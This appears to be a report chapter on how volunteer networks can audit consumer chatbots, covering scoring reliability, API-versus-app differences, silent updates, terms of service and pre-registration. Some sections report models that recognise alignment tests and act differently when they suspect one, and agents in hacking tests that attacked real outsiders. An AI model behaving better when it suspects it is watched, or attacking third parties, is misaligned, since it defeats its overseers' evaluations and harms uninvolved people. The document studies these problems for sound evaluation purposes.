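Public broadcasters have come closest to doing this for chatbots. In February 2025 the BBC published a study of how OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and Perplexity answered questions about the news. It then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, to repeat the study with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives the method and results.

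The organisers took 30 questions from real search queries, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Eighteen broadcasters translated them, and the other four asked them in English. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put every question to the free version of each assistant, in a new conversation with the default settings. Finland's Yle did this in both Finnish and Swedish. Journalists scored 2,709 of the 2,760 possible answers. Broadcasters could also add their own questions, which the main results exclude.

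The participating broadcasters had 271 of their journalists score the answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. The journalists rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, missing context, and "editorialization", meaning opinions the assistant had added that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster. On each point they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so later developments in a story did not count against it.

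Before the journalists started, coordinators briefed them with written and video material that included examples of minor and significant problems for every rating question. Afterwards, each broadcaster's project team checked whether the evidence supported each "significant" rating and whether the rating was in the right category. The team settled inconsistencies by comparing similar cases and sometimes asking the journalist. The central team then did a second round of checks on all the data.

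The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. If minor issues are included, the figure is 81%. Gemini did much worse than the others overall, but its problems were mainly with sources:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
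| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

The accuracy column comes from the counts in the report's appendix and leaves out misquotation, which the journalists rated separately. Gemini had the lowest error rate on this measure. With misquotation included, all four assistants fell between 18% and 22%. Gemini had mostly failed to link to a source that supported what it wrote, but someone who read only the headline might conclude that it got the news wrong three times out of four. A network should publish a separate rate for each behaviour, because a combined figure depends heavily on which behaviours the organisers include.

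### What the 45% depends on

The broadcasters started from popular searches and chose the questions on which the most broadcasters had published something, rather than questions meant to trip the assistants up. But these 30 questions are not a random sample of what people ask about the news, and the choice of questions made a large difference to the results. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. Having more broadcasters ask the same 30 questions would not have made the sample more representative, just as rerunning a fixed set of prompts doesn't.

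The wording of the prompts may also have affected the results. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see how the assistants handled their journalism. Journalists did not mark an assistant down for using other sources. But Gemini often attributed a claim to the broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published, and the EBU suspects that the request may have prompted this. Most people probably don't ask for a particular broadcaster, so Gemini's sourcing might look better in everyday use. The test may also have helped the assistants, because broadcasters that normally block them from their websites lifted the blocks for it.

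The journalists' employers also had an interest in the outcome. The EBU argues in the same report that AI assistants may be drawing audiences away from publishers, and it calls for action from developers and regulators. Hiding each assistant's name guarded against a journalist marking Gemini down out of dislike for Google, but a journalist who disliked chatbots could still have marked down all four. Some journalists may also have guessed which assistant they were scoring, since several broadcasters noticed that Copilot's answers tended to be short and ChatGPT's long.

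One remedy would be to mix in some answers written by human journalists without telling the scorers. If the scorers found significant issues in 5% of the journalists' answers, the 45% would be damning, but if they found them in 30%, much of the 45% would reflect a strict standard. *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, a study covering 15 countries, included a similar check. Experts wrote a short text on each topic, and a different group used those texts as a guide when scoring the chatbots. Some of that second group also scored the experts' texts to calibrate the scoring.

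The most serious gap is that the EBU gives no figure for how often two journalists would have given the same answer the same rating. This seems to matter, because the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. With about 120 answers each, nearly all the broadcasters would have fallen between about 36% and 54% by chance if the true rate had been 45% everywhere. The assistants may have been worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may have been stricter, but nobody can separate the two because each newsroom scored only its own answers. The EBU accepts that differences in interpretation probably contributed, and it warns against using the data to compare countries.

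Exchanging answers would have helped. Four broadcasters (the BBC, Canada's CBC, Germany's DW and NPR in the United States) worked in English, so each could have scored 30 of the others' answers. ASER's state teams similarly recheck one another's villages.

The checking was also one-sided. Project teams reviewed every significant issue that a journalist had reported, so they could remove false alarms. The report describes no equivalent search for significant issues that journalists had missed, apart from a check that they had recorded sourcing problems correctly. Missed issues would make the published rate too low, and journalists could easily have missed some, since they said that checking a single answer could take several hours.

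### Had the assistants improved?

The BBC scored 362 answers in its first round and 237 in its second, including answers to its own extra questions. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. If the answers were independent, chance is an unlikely explanation for that fall (*z* ≈ 3.4). The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance (*z* ≈ 1.6).

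The improvement still might not be due to better assistants. Coordinating so many broadcasters in the second round meant choosing the questions further in advance, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, which assistants are known to struggle with. On the other hand, the BBC used paid versions of three assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, which would tend to make the improvement look smaller than it was. The EBU presents the comparison only as a sign of the general direction, which is about all it can support.

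In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published another round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers an event in Geneva that July, still cites the October 2025 figures. At least some of the assistants had changed by then. ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o during the test, but GPT-5 had replaced it before the results came out.

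Others have tried smaller tests that are easier to repeat. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact spent ten weeks asking chatbots the same questions every day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first of a planned series, staff scored repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. They published the questions, their own reference answers and their analysis. Asking every day let them check whether a chatbot contradicted itself from one day to the next.

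### What volunteers can score quickly

A volunteer can score an answer quickly if the evidence is in the answer itself. She can see whether a chatbot refused a request, gave a helpline number, claimed to be human, or returned a sexualised picture of the person in a submitted photograph. But she needs knowledge or research to judge whether an answer leaves out important context or whether a dose of medicine is safe.

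Reference answers can make some behaviours easy for volunteers to score. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). A volunteer who has a short note with the correct facts can see whether the chatbot challenged the premise. An expert can write the note once for hundreds of scorers to use.

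The network can also start scoring in the middle, as ASER does with reading. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot won't give weight-loss tips to users who say they have an eating disorder. The scorer first decides whether the answer contains a specific way to eat less or lose weight. This decision alone determines whether the answer counts as a failure. If the answer contains such advice, she then decides whether the user could follow it without asking anything further. If it doesn't, she decides whether the chatbot suggested a doctor, a helpline or someone else to talk to. These two yes-or-no decisions place each answer at one of four levels, and the scorer never has to judge how dangerous the advice is.

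The scoring guide should include real answers that narrowly pass or narrowly fail, as the broadcasters' briefing did, because scorers rarely disagree about obvious cases. It also needs rules for error messages, for answers that begin with a refusal but then provide what was requested, and for answers that a scorer doesn't understand. A free-text box for failures makes later checking easier. The EBU's published toolkit sorts the problems its journalists found into categories, which a network could use as a starting point for probes about news. Organisers should try the guide on a few dozen answers, rewrite whatever caused disagreement, and then keep it unchanged until the round ends.

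Candidates can then score a practice set of answers that experts have already classified. This would test the skill the network needs more directly than ASER's quiz does. The organisers should count missed failures and false alarms separately, because if only five of 100 practice answers are failures, someone who marks every answer as a pass will get 95% right.

The broadcasters' 271 journalists scored only about 11 answers each, including those to the extra questions. That gave them little chance to get used to the guide, and it was too few answers to show whether a particular journalist was unusually strict. ASER has to spread the scoring across many people because whoever visits a village has to do the testing there. An AI network can have many people in different places collect answers while a smaller group, with several people for each language, does all the scoring.

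### Correcting agreement for chance

To find out how consistent its scorers are, a network has two of them score the same answers independently. The simplest measure is the share of answers on which they agree, but this can be misleading when failures are uncommon. Suppose two scorers, Amina and Ben, each read 200 answers:

| | Ben: failure | Ben: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amina: failure** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
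| **Amina: acceptable** | 12 | 168 | 180 |
| **Total** | 24 | 176 | 200 |

They agree on 180 answers, or 90%. But a third scorer who marked every answer acceptable without reading them would also agree with Amina 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *pₒ* is the share of answers on which two scorers agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*).

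Amina marks 10% of answers as failures and Ben 12%. If they did so at random at those rates, they would agree on "failure" for 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2% of answers and on "acceptable" for 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2%, so *pₑ* is 0.804. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49. It would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the scorer who reads nothing gets exactly 0.

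Many researchers regard a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 as moderate and look for at least 0.6, and often 0.8, before they rely on the scores. Disagreement between scorers leaves the failure rate uncertain. Amina and Ben agree on only 12 failures, or 6% of the answers, but at least one of them marked 32, or 16%. A developer who claimed a rate of 10% could be right or wrong depending on how the network settled the other 20 cases. Usually a third scorer settles them without seeing the first two scores. If there are many such cases, the organisers should rewrite the guide and score the answers again.

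Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If only one answer in 100 is a failure, a few disagreements can produce a low kappa even when the scorers are careful. A network should publish all four counts alongside kappa so readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer. No measure of agreement can show that the scorers are right, because two people can misread the guide in the same way. To check whether they are right, the network needs to slip in some answers that experts have already scored.

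### Looking for missed failures

Scoring every answer twice doubles the work. When failures are rare, rechecking only the answers that the first scorer marked as failures takes much less work, but it makes the measured failure rate too low because it removes false alarms without adding the failures that the first scorer missed.

Suppose a network has 3,000 answers and the first scorers mark 60 as failures, a rate of 2%. A second look confirms 45 of these, lowering the rate to 1.5%. The network then rechecks a random 300 of the 2,940 answers marked acceptable and finds three failures. If the same 1% rate holds for all 2,940, the first scorers missed about 29 failures. Adding these to the 45 confirmed failures gives a best estimate of 74, or 2.5%, which is higher than the original 2%.

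That estimate is rough because it relies heavily on three answers. The true number of missed failures could plausibly be from about 6 to 85, which would put the rate between 1.7% and 4.3%. To narrow the range, a network would have to recheck more of the acceptable answers. Even a small random recheck, though, shows whether missed failures are a serious problem.

### When a language model can do the scoring

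Some scoring needs no judgement, so a simple program can do it. The EBU used one to find answers without links by searching for "http". A network could use a language model to score behaviours that need some reading. The government institutes that test AI have been considering how to combine these methods. Ten of them, including Kenya's, Singapore's and the UK's, belong to an international network for AI measurement. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AISI, reports that Singapore's institute has published advice on combining fixed rules, language models and people. The institutes' joint guidance also covers how to keep tests comparable, both in generating answers and in scoring them.

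AI judges can look more accurate than they are. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test of how chatbots handle the news, in which the company adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with a consensus of experts 86% of the time. Forum AI also found at least one factual error in about 30% of the answers. The 86% may cover other kinds of judgement as well, but suppose, as an illustration, that it referred only to spotting such errors. A judge that never found an error would then agree with the experts about 70% of the time. For a judge that found errors about as often as the experts did, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.67, which is respectable but less impressive than 86% sounds.

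A judge model adjusted until it matches people may fit the answers used for the adjustment but do worse on new ones. The network should therefore measure agreement on answers it kept out of the adjustment, separately for each behaviour and language. If two trained people reach a kappa of 0.8 with each other and the model reaches only 0.5 with them, the model isn't ready. If the people reach only 0.5 with each other, the problem is probably in the scoring guide, and using a model won't fix it.

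Once a network knows how often its judge makes mistakes, it can correct for them. If the judge marks a share *o* of all answers as failures, catches a share *s* of the real failures, and wrongly marks a share *f* of the acceptable answers, the true failure rate is

*p* = (*o* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose the judge marks 6% of answers as failures, catches 90% of real failures and wrongly marks 2% of acceptable answers. The true rate is then 0.04 / 0.88, or about 4.5%. The correction becomes unreliable when real failures are rarer than false alarms. If the true rate were 0.5%, more than four-fifths of the answers the judge marked would be acceptable, and a small mistake in estimating the false-alarm rate *f* could double the result or reduce it to zero. In that case, people have to read everything the judge marked, plus a random sample of what it passed.

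An AI model used as a judge shouldn't come from the company whose product it is scoring, since it may share that product's blind spots. Asking the same model ten times is also no substitute for ten scorers. The model's provider may update it, which the network can detect by having it score the same 100 old answers every month. If those scores shift, the judge has changed, and the organisers need to compare it with people again before they publish a trend.

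## Testing the system the public uses

Even a network with consistent scorers will publish a misleading failure rate if its volunteers test a different version of the chatbot from the one the public uses. Two people who open it on the same day may get different models, filters and standing instructions, usually without knowing it.

### The API against the app

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, measured how far the API and the app can differ. They wrote 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, delusions and fringe science, and had another AI model play a user who kept each conversation going for 20 turns. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both through the API and in ChatGPT's chat window, where research assistants copied every message by hand. Two research assistants scored the replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true,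 and for helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. OpenAI's documentation describes the two API versions as the models behind the ChatGPT website, a match that the Canadian audit by Steel and colleagues lacked.

GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the chat window. OpenAI's objection that the API lacks some of ChatGPT's protections therefore fits the results for GPT-4o but not GPT-5, and a network can't correct API results by assuming that ChatGPT is safer.

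Testing through the API also made the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 look larger than it did in the chat window. GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was three times GPT-5's in the chat window, while the same figures imply a ratio of about six or more through the API. The sample was small, with fourteen conversations per condition. The two assistants' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, but the main results were the same with either assistant's scores.

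Matching the settings removes some of these differences. To compare health answers, *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) gave the API the same web search and level of reasoning that ChatGPT appeared to use. Every GPT-5.4 answer in ChatGPT still began with a short preamble about its approach, while the API answers did not. A network has to decide beforehand whether text like this counts as part of the answer. The study counted it because users see it.

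### What can differ between two sessions

A developer can change a product without changing the model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) distinguish changes to the model, changes to the rest of the deployed system, and changes that affect only what a particular user encounters, such as when a chatbot switches models mid-conversation. A label such as "GPT-5" names a product line that can cover many versions. Of the seven developers in their sample that ran both an API and a chatbot, none disclosed which dated version of its model the chatbot was using.

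| What can differ | Why it matters | What the volunteer does |
|---|---|---|
| App or API | Filters and instructions may differ | Uses the app or website, and records the device and app version |
| Free or paid plan | Free users may get other models, or a smaller one after reaching a limit | Records the plan and any notice about limits |
| Country | Local law may require extra blocking | Tests from home and records the country |
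| Age setting | Accounts for teenagers may have stricter rules | Records the age on the account |
| Memory | Earlier conversations can affect the answer | Records whether memory is on |
| Routing | Similar requests may go to different models | Leaves the default selected and records the name on screen |
| Silent updates | Yesterday's answers may come from another version | Records the exact time |

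Memory is the hardest of these to handle. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't influence the next, and a network should do the same for most probes. But a temporary chat cannot show how a chatbot responds to someone who has confided in it for six months, because those responses draw on the earlier conversations. The network could run a smaller set of probes on accounts with a prepared conversation history and report those results separately.

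Testing age settings also raises an ethical problem. An adult who enters a false date of birth is probably breaking the terms of service, and nobody should recruit 14-year-olds to ask a chatbot about self-harm. The developer could supply test accounts set to a teenager's age, but then it would know which accounts to watch. Results from such accounts need a label explaining that the developer could identify them.

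### What to write down

For every probe, the volunteer records the date, time and time zone, a code for the account, and everything in the table above. She also saves the full transcript, including warnings, error messages and links. She should preferably make a screen recording too, because typed text is easy to alter. The organisers store the list linking codes to people separately from the logs, and remove personal details before publishing.

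A volunteer also has to log every attempt. If she discards a dull answer and saves only the next one, the failure rate will be wrong, and nobody will be able to tell from the transcripts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks professional evaluators for much the same information: the model and its settings, the tools and safeguards in place, and the number of attempts. OpenAI would find it hard to object to volunteers who kept such a record.

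### Noticing a silent update

Between May 2024 and late 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek served a succession of different models under the name "deepseek-chat". Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases in 19 months. DeepSeek announced these releases, but only two of the nine developers in the study flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. When Kirgis and colleagues retested GPT-5 under the same API name after two months, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

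Outsiders can detect some of these changes cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes more than four months of hourly checks on 189 API endpoints, the addresses at which software reaches a model. The checks found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. They rely on the probabilities that some APIs report for each possible next word, which a chatbot's website doesn't show. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a method for users with no special access, but it also tests the API rather than the app. A network could use such tools as an early warning, but they would miss changes made only to the app.

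To test the app, the network needs a small fixed set of probes that volunteers send every day. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running AI systems safely, proposes a simple way to measure change between versions: the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes, such as from an answer to a refusal. Outsiders don't know when one version replaces another, so they have to compare results from different days.

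Some outcomes will differ from day to day even if the system hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which unchanged versions contradicted themselves 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. If a network sends 30 probes a day and the higher figure applies, it should expect about two differences from the day before. Seven or more would occur by chance on about one day in 250, so the network could set its alarm at seven. An update that altered the outcome of nine probes would trigger the alarm, but one that altered three would trigger it only about 12% of the time. Comparing whole weeks would catch smaller changes, because a real change lasts and random variation mostly averages out.

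The measure misses changes within a type of outcome. If a chatbot keeps answering questions about medicines but starts getting the doses wrong, every outcome is still recorded as "answered". *RADE* therefore recommends scoring correctness as well, and testing each update on both the permanent set and a fresh one.

An alarm shows that something changed, but not what. The volunteers can repeat the 30 probes the same evening from other accounts to rule out a problem with a single account. If the change is real, the network should end the current round and report the results from before and after it separately, because an average across two versions wouldn't accurately describe either one. The daily probes shouldn't count towards the published failure rate, because the developer receives them more often than the network's other prompts and could more easily recognise them.

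### If the developer recognises the testers

A developer that wanted to look good could fairly easily identify a careless network's accounts, for example if forty new accounts sent identical text within the same hour. It could then give those accounts a more cautious model or stricter filters. It could also train on the test prompts, which might happen by accident if it trains on users' conversations generally. None of the evidence here shows that an AI company has singled out outside testers, but a network should be able to tell if one does.

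The precedent is ASER's confidential list of villages, which keeps an official who wants to improve the results from knowing where to send tutors. Everyone knows which chatbots the network will test, so it has to keep the questions secret instead, and they stay secret only until someone sends them to a chatbot.

The network can keep its test prompts secret only temporarily. If it replaces a third of them each month, each prompt stays in use for about three months. The organisers can then publish it so that readers and the developer can judge whether it was fair. Until then, each volunteer needs to see only her own share. Volunteers can also opt out of having their conversations used for training, where the product allows it, but this changes a setting that many users leave alone, and the company can still see the conversations.

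The network should also test through ordinary accounts, which is a reason to have many volunteers. Requests from a single script all come from one place and one payment card, whereas a few probes from each of two hundred existing users, sent whenever suits them, look like ordinary use. The organisers shouldn't announce when a round will start. The test accounts will eventually become recognisable anyway, so the organisers should replace some volunteers after every round.

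This turnover also lets the network detect special treatment. Suppose it randomly divides 600 comparable probes between long-serving accounts and new ones, matched for country, plan and memory settings. If the failure rate is 4% for the old accounts and 10% for the new ones, chance is an unlikely explanation (*z* ≈ 2.9). The difference might have an innocent cause, such as automatic filters that become stricter for accounts with a record of risky requests, but the newer accounts would still better reflect what most people get.

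### If the model suspects a test

Ordinary accounts and secret questions may not be enough if the model can recognise a test from the conversation itself. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) discusses the hacking test in which Mythos 5 had acted against real people. The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes a larger experiment in which AISI gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each one tried to attack outsiders.

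Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Among its successors, Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models' written reasoning also raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of conduct instead of skill, far more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say with confidence how much of the decline comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

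Suspicion can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, and in 89% its reasoning described the results it saw as fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had treated the targets as real.

Newer models do not always mention tests more often. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found less unprompted suspicion of being tested in a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5. But models do seem to be getting better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 test conversations from 333 real ones. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their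 predecessors. The benchmark asks the question outright, so it doesn't show how often models would consider it unprompted, or act on the answer.

The accuracy of a measured failure rate depends less on how often a chatbot suspects a test than on whether it suspects probes more often than similar real conversations. Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of requests when it doesn't suspect a test, and never fails when it does. If it suspects half of the probes but only a tenth of the real conversations, the network will measure a failure rate of 5% while users experience 9%. If it suspects both equally often, the network's figure will be right, no matter how often that is.

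The best defence is therefore to write probes that resemble real messages. *EvalDetectBench* includes a question about whether a conversation shows "spontaneous phrasing, informal tone, or reactive follow-ups", and a probe written by a committee may have none of these. Volunteers could put each probe into their own words, provided the organisers check that the request is still the same. Before a round, the organisers could also mix their probes with real messages from public collections, have a model pick out the tests, and rewrite whatever it picks. They should use a downloadable model on their own computer, since using the developer's chatbot would reveal the probes to the developer.

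This works better for short questions than for long tasks. In earlier work that Li and colleagues build on, models scored up to 0.83 at spotting tests among conversations of all kinds and up to 0.95 among those where an AI agent carries out a task. The downloadable model may also be worse at spotting tests than the product. And volunteers can't measure the remaining suspicion as AISI did, because AISI could read the models' full reasoning, which chatbot users generally can't.

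Professional evaluators with better access have the same difficulty. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often referred to being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for OpenAI, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when good results might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that in 52% of those runs it showed clear signs of having recognised an alignment test.

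### Terms of service

Volunteers who do all this may be breaking their contract with the developer. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers had terms that could restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid it. The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI forbid certain uses that help a competitor, and a company could interpret these clauses broadly enough to cover benchmarking. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under such a clause in 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Volunteers who aren't building a rival product have a good argument that these clauses don't apply to them.

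Rules about content are a more direct obstacle. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five developers' terms as of November 2025. All five forbade some form of platform abuse, which often included bypassing a product's safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also barred users from generating harmful content, such as material that promotes suicide or eating disorders. The paper concludes that the terms would prohibit red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses, however valuable the results.

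A volunteer who asks what a worried or curious person might ask, without tricks, faces less risk under the terms of use than someone looking for a way past the filters. But the terms don't specify exactly which testing is allowed. A network needs legal advice in each country where it works, and it should tell volunteers before they join that they could lose their accounts, which would be a real loss for someone with years of work stored in a chatbot. A separate account protects that work but looks less like an ordinary user's.

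The law protects AI testers less than it protects people who look for security flaws in software. The lawyer Harley Geiger pointed out at a 2024 workshop that existing law covers security testing but needs to cover tests for bias and harmful output explicitly (summarised in Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of seven leading developers fully protected outside evaluators, and that companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws.

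Its remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith. A complete one would protect testers both from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. There are several versions of the idea:

- Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbour for non-commercial benchmarking, on condition that testers disclose their methods and notify the company within a set time.
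- Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to the terms, for projects with ethical oversight.
- HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, has wording that a company can adopt for "Good Faith AI Research". It covers only that company's own systems and doesn't bind anyone else, so a chatbot that runs on another firm's model would need two promises.

Safe harbours conflict with unannounced testing. A company can't promise to leave the testers' accounts alone unless it knows which they are, and once it knows, it can treat them differently. The protection could instead apply afterwards. The company would suspend accounts by its usual rules and restore them when the network showed that they had been used for testing. The testers would lose a few days' data, and the log would record the suspensions, which are part of how the product responds.

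A developer's own testing programme can find serious problems before release, but it can't provide an unannounced check on the developer. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI vets the members of its red-team network, commissions their work and can choose who does it, and some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year.

Laws on researchers' access to data may not help either. The EU and Britain both require online platforms to share some data with researchers, but Davidson and colleagues find it unclear whether those rules cover chatbots. If they did, researchers might learn what people ask, which would give a network a better basis for choosing test prompts, but the right to data would not include permission to send them.

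### Rules for the testers

Nobody in the network should request illegal material. If a product returns some anyway, the volunteer stops, makes no copies, and tells a named organiser, who reports it to the authorities. Organisers need to know what local law requires before testing starts, because in some places even keeping the evidence could be an offence.

Probes must also leave out real third parties. Pictures should show consenting adults or invented people, and stories should not use the names of neighbours or politicians. This matters more as chatbots become able to send emails, fill in forms and buy things. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a hacking test on the live internet in which agents acted against real people or organisations in ten of the 122 runs across all models. The conditions were deliberately permissive, so the result is weak evidence of how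 often a consumer product would do the same. But volunteers, unlike AISI, have no security team watching for unusual traffic. They should disconnect email, calendars and payment cards from the test account, and a network that wants to test agents should build its own websites for them to visit. Organisers should also find out whether a product can alert a relative or the emergency services when a user seems suicidal, so that a probe doesn't frighten someone or call out an ambulance needlessly.

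Testers also need protection from distressing material. Someone who sends ten probes about self-harm may find the answers upsetting, and a small team that scores all the answers will read far more of them. Volunteers should choose their topics from a list and be free to drop one without giving a reason. Organisers can mix distressing material with dull material, limit how much of it anyone reads in a day, blur images until the scorer asks to see them, and provide a trained person to talk to. People in the middle of a crisis shouldn't work on probes about it, even if they volunteer.

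### What deeper access adds

Brundage and colleagues would not count any of this as an audit, because their definition of an audit requires access to confidential information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At the first, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more internal information, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors would check continuously and could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important.

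*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a separate scale for access to the model. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send requests and read the output, but they may get a version without filters or refusals. At higher levels they see some of the model's internal signals, and at the highest they can inspect all of them and retrain the model. Someone who can test only the commercial product falls below the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues object that filters can hide what the model can do, and that usage limits may keep samples too small.

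These objections have less force against a test of what the product does, since the filters are part of the product.

| Question | Ordinary accounts | Deep-access audit |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the product give a bad answer to these prompts? | Yes | Yes, if the auditors test the live product |
| Did the model refuse, or did a filter stop it? | Rarely | Yes, by switching the filter off |
| What could the model do without safeguards? | No | Yes, with a version that doesn't refuse |
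| Did the developer leave out unwelcome results? | No, though a discrepancy may raise the question | Possibly, from internal records and interviews |
| Can other people repeat the test? | Yes, once the probes retire | Seldom, because much of the evidence is confidential |

Outside auditors often have to finish before a release, and Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Volunteers can't start until the product is public, but they can keep testing for as long as it exists. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, with automated monitoring to show when those conclusions no longer hold. A network's daily probes could do some of that monitoring for the consumer app.

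Auditors with access to the developer's filters and routing rules could check directly whether any rule treats the testers' accounts differently, which volunteers can only infer from statistics.

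## Publishing results that others can trust

By the end of a round, a testing network has hundreds or thousands of scored answers and a lot of freedom in how to report them. It could report only the topic where the model did worst, or pick the definition of "failure" that makes the best headline. Developers have the same freedom when they write a system card, and readers have no more reason to trust volunteers with it. The network can give up most of this freedom by following a procedure that outsiders can check.

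### Registering the plan

In many sciences, researchers pre-register a study. Before collecting data, they deposit a plan of what they will test and how they will analyse the results, somewhere they can't change it later. This stops them from trying several analyses and reporting only the most striking one. Suppose a product's failure rate is exactly what its developer claims, and the network analyses the answers in five ways, for example by counting error messages as failures or leaving them out. Each analysis has a 5% chance of wrongly contradicting the claim. If the five were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Analyses of the same answers overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still more than 5%.

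Pre-registration is best practice for AI tests, according to the AAIMES (Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance that ten government bodies issued in July 2026. Their version is unusually strict because evaluators review and approve both the experiments and a draft report of the results before they start setting up the model. A testing network checking a claim of "at most 1%" failures with 600 independent probes could likewise write its conclusions in advance, stating for each possible number of failures whether the result contradicts the claim, supports it or leaves the matter unsettled. The plan also has to fix the number of probes, or the organisers could keep testing until they had enough failures to publish.

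Answers that the organisers used to try out the scoring guide can't count towards the result. The AAIMES guidance calls mixing trial and final material one of the most common and consequential mistakes evaluators make when adjusting a test. It suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and the rest for the final result. That split suits someone trying many settings to find a model's best performance, but a network needs only a few dozen trial answers.

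If the network published its plan before testing, the developer would know what was coming and when. The network can avoid this by first publishing only a digital fingerprint of the plan and prompts, which is a short code that a standard program calculates from the file. Changing a single comma produces a different code, and nobody can work out the prompts from the code. When the network later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the file is the original. The organisers should number their plans and eventually publish every one with its results. Otherwise they could register ten plans and publish only the one that made a developer look bad.

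ASER shows the value of a fixed calendar. In 2005 its founders committed to a survey every year for five years, and they kept going until 2014. Since 2016 the basic survey has followed a two-year cycle, which the pandemic interrupted in 2020. ASER Centre releases the results in January so that districts have current figures when they plan the next school year. A published timetable also makes it harder for an organiser to hold back a round until an election or skip a year in which children did better. An AI network can announce its publication dates while keeping its testing dates secret.

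### Giving the developer a chance to reply

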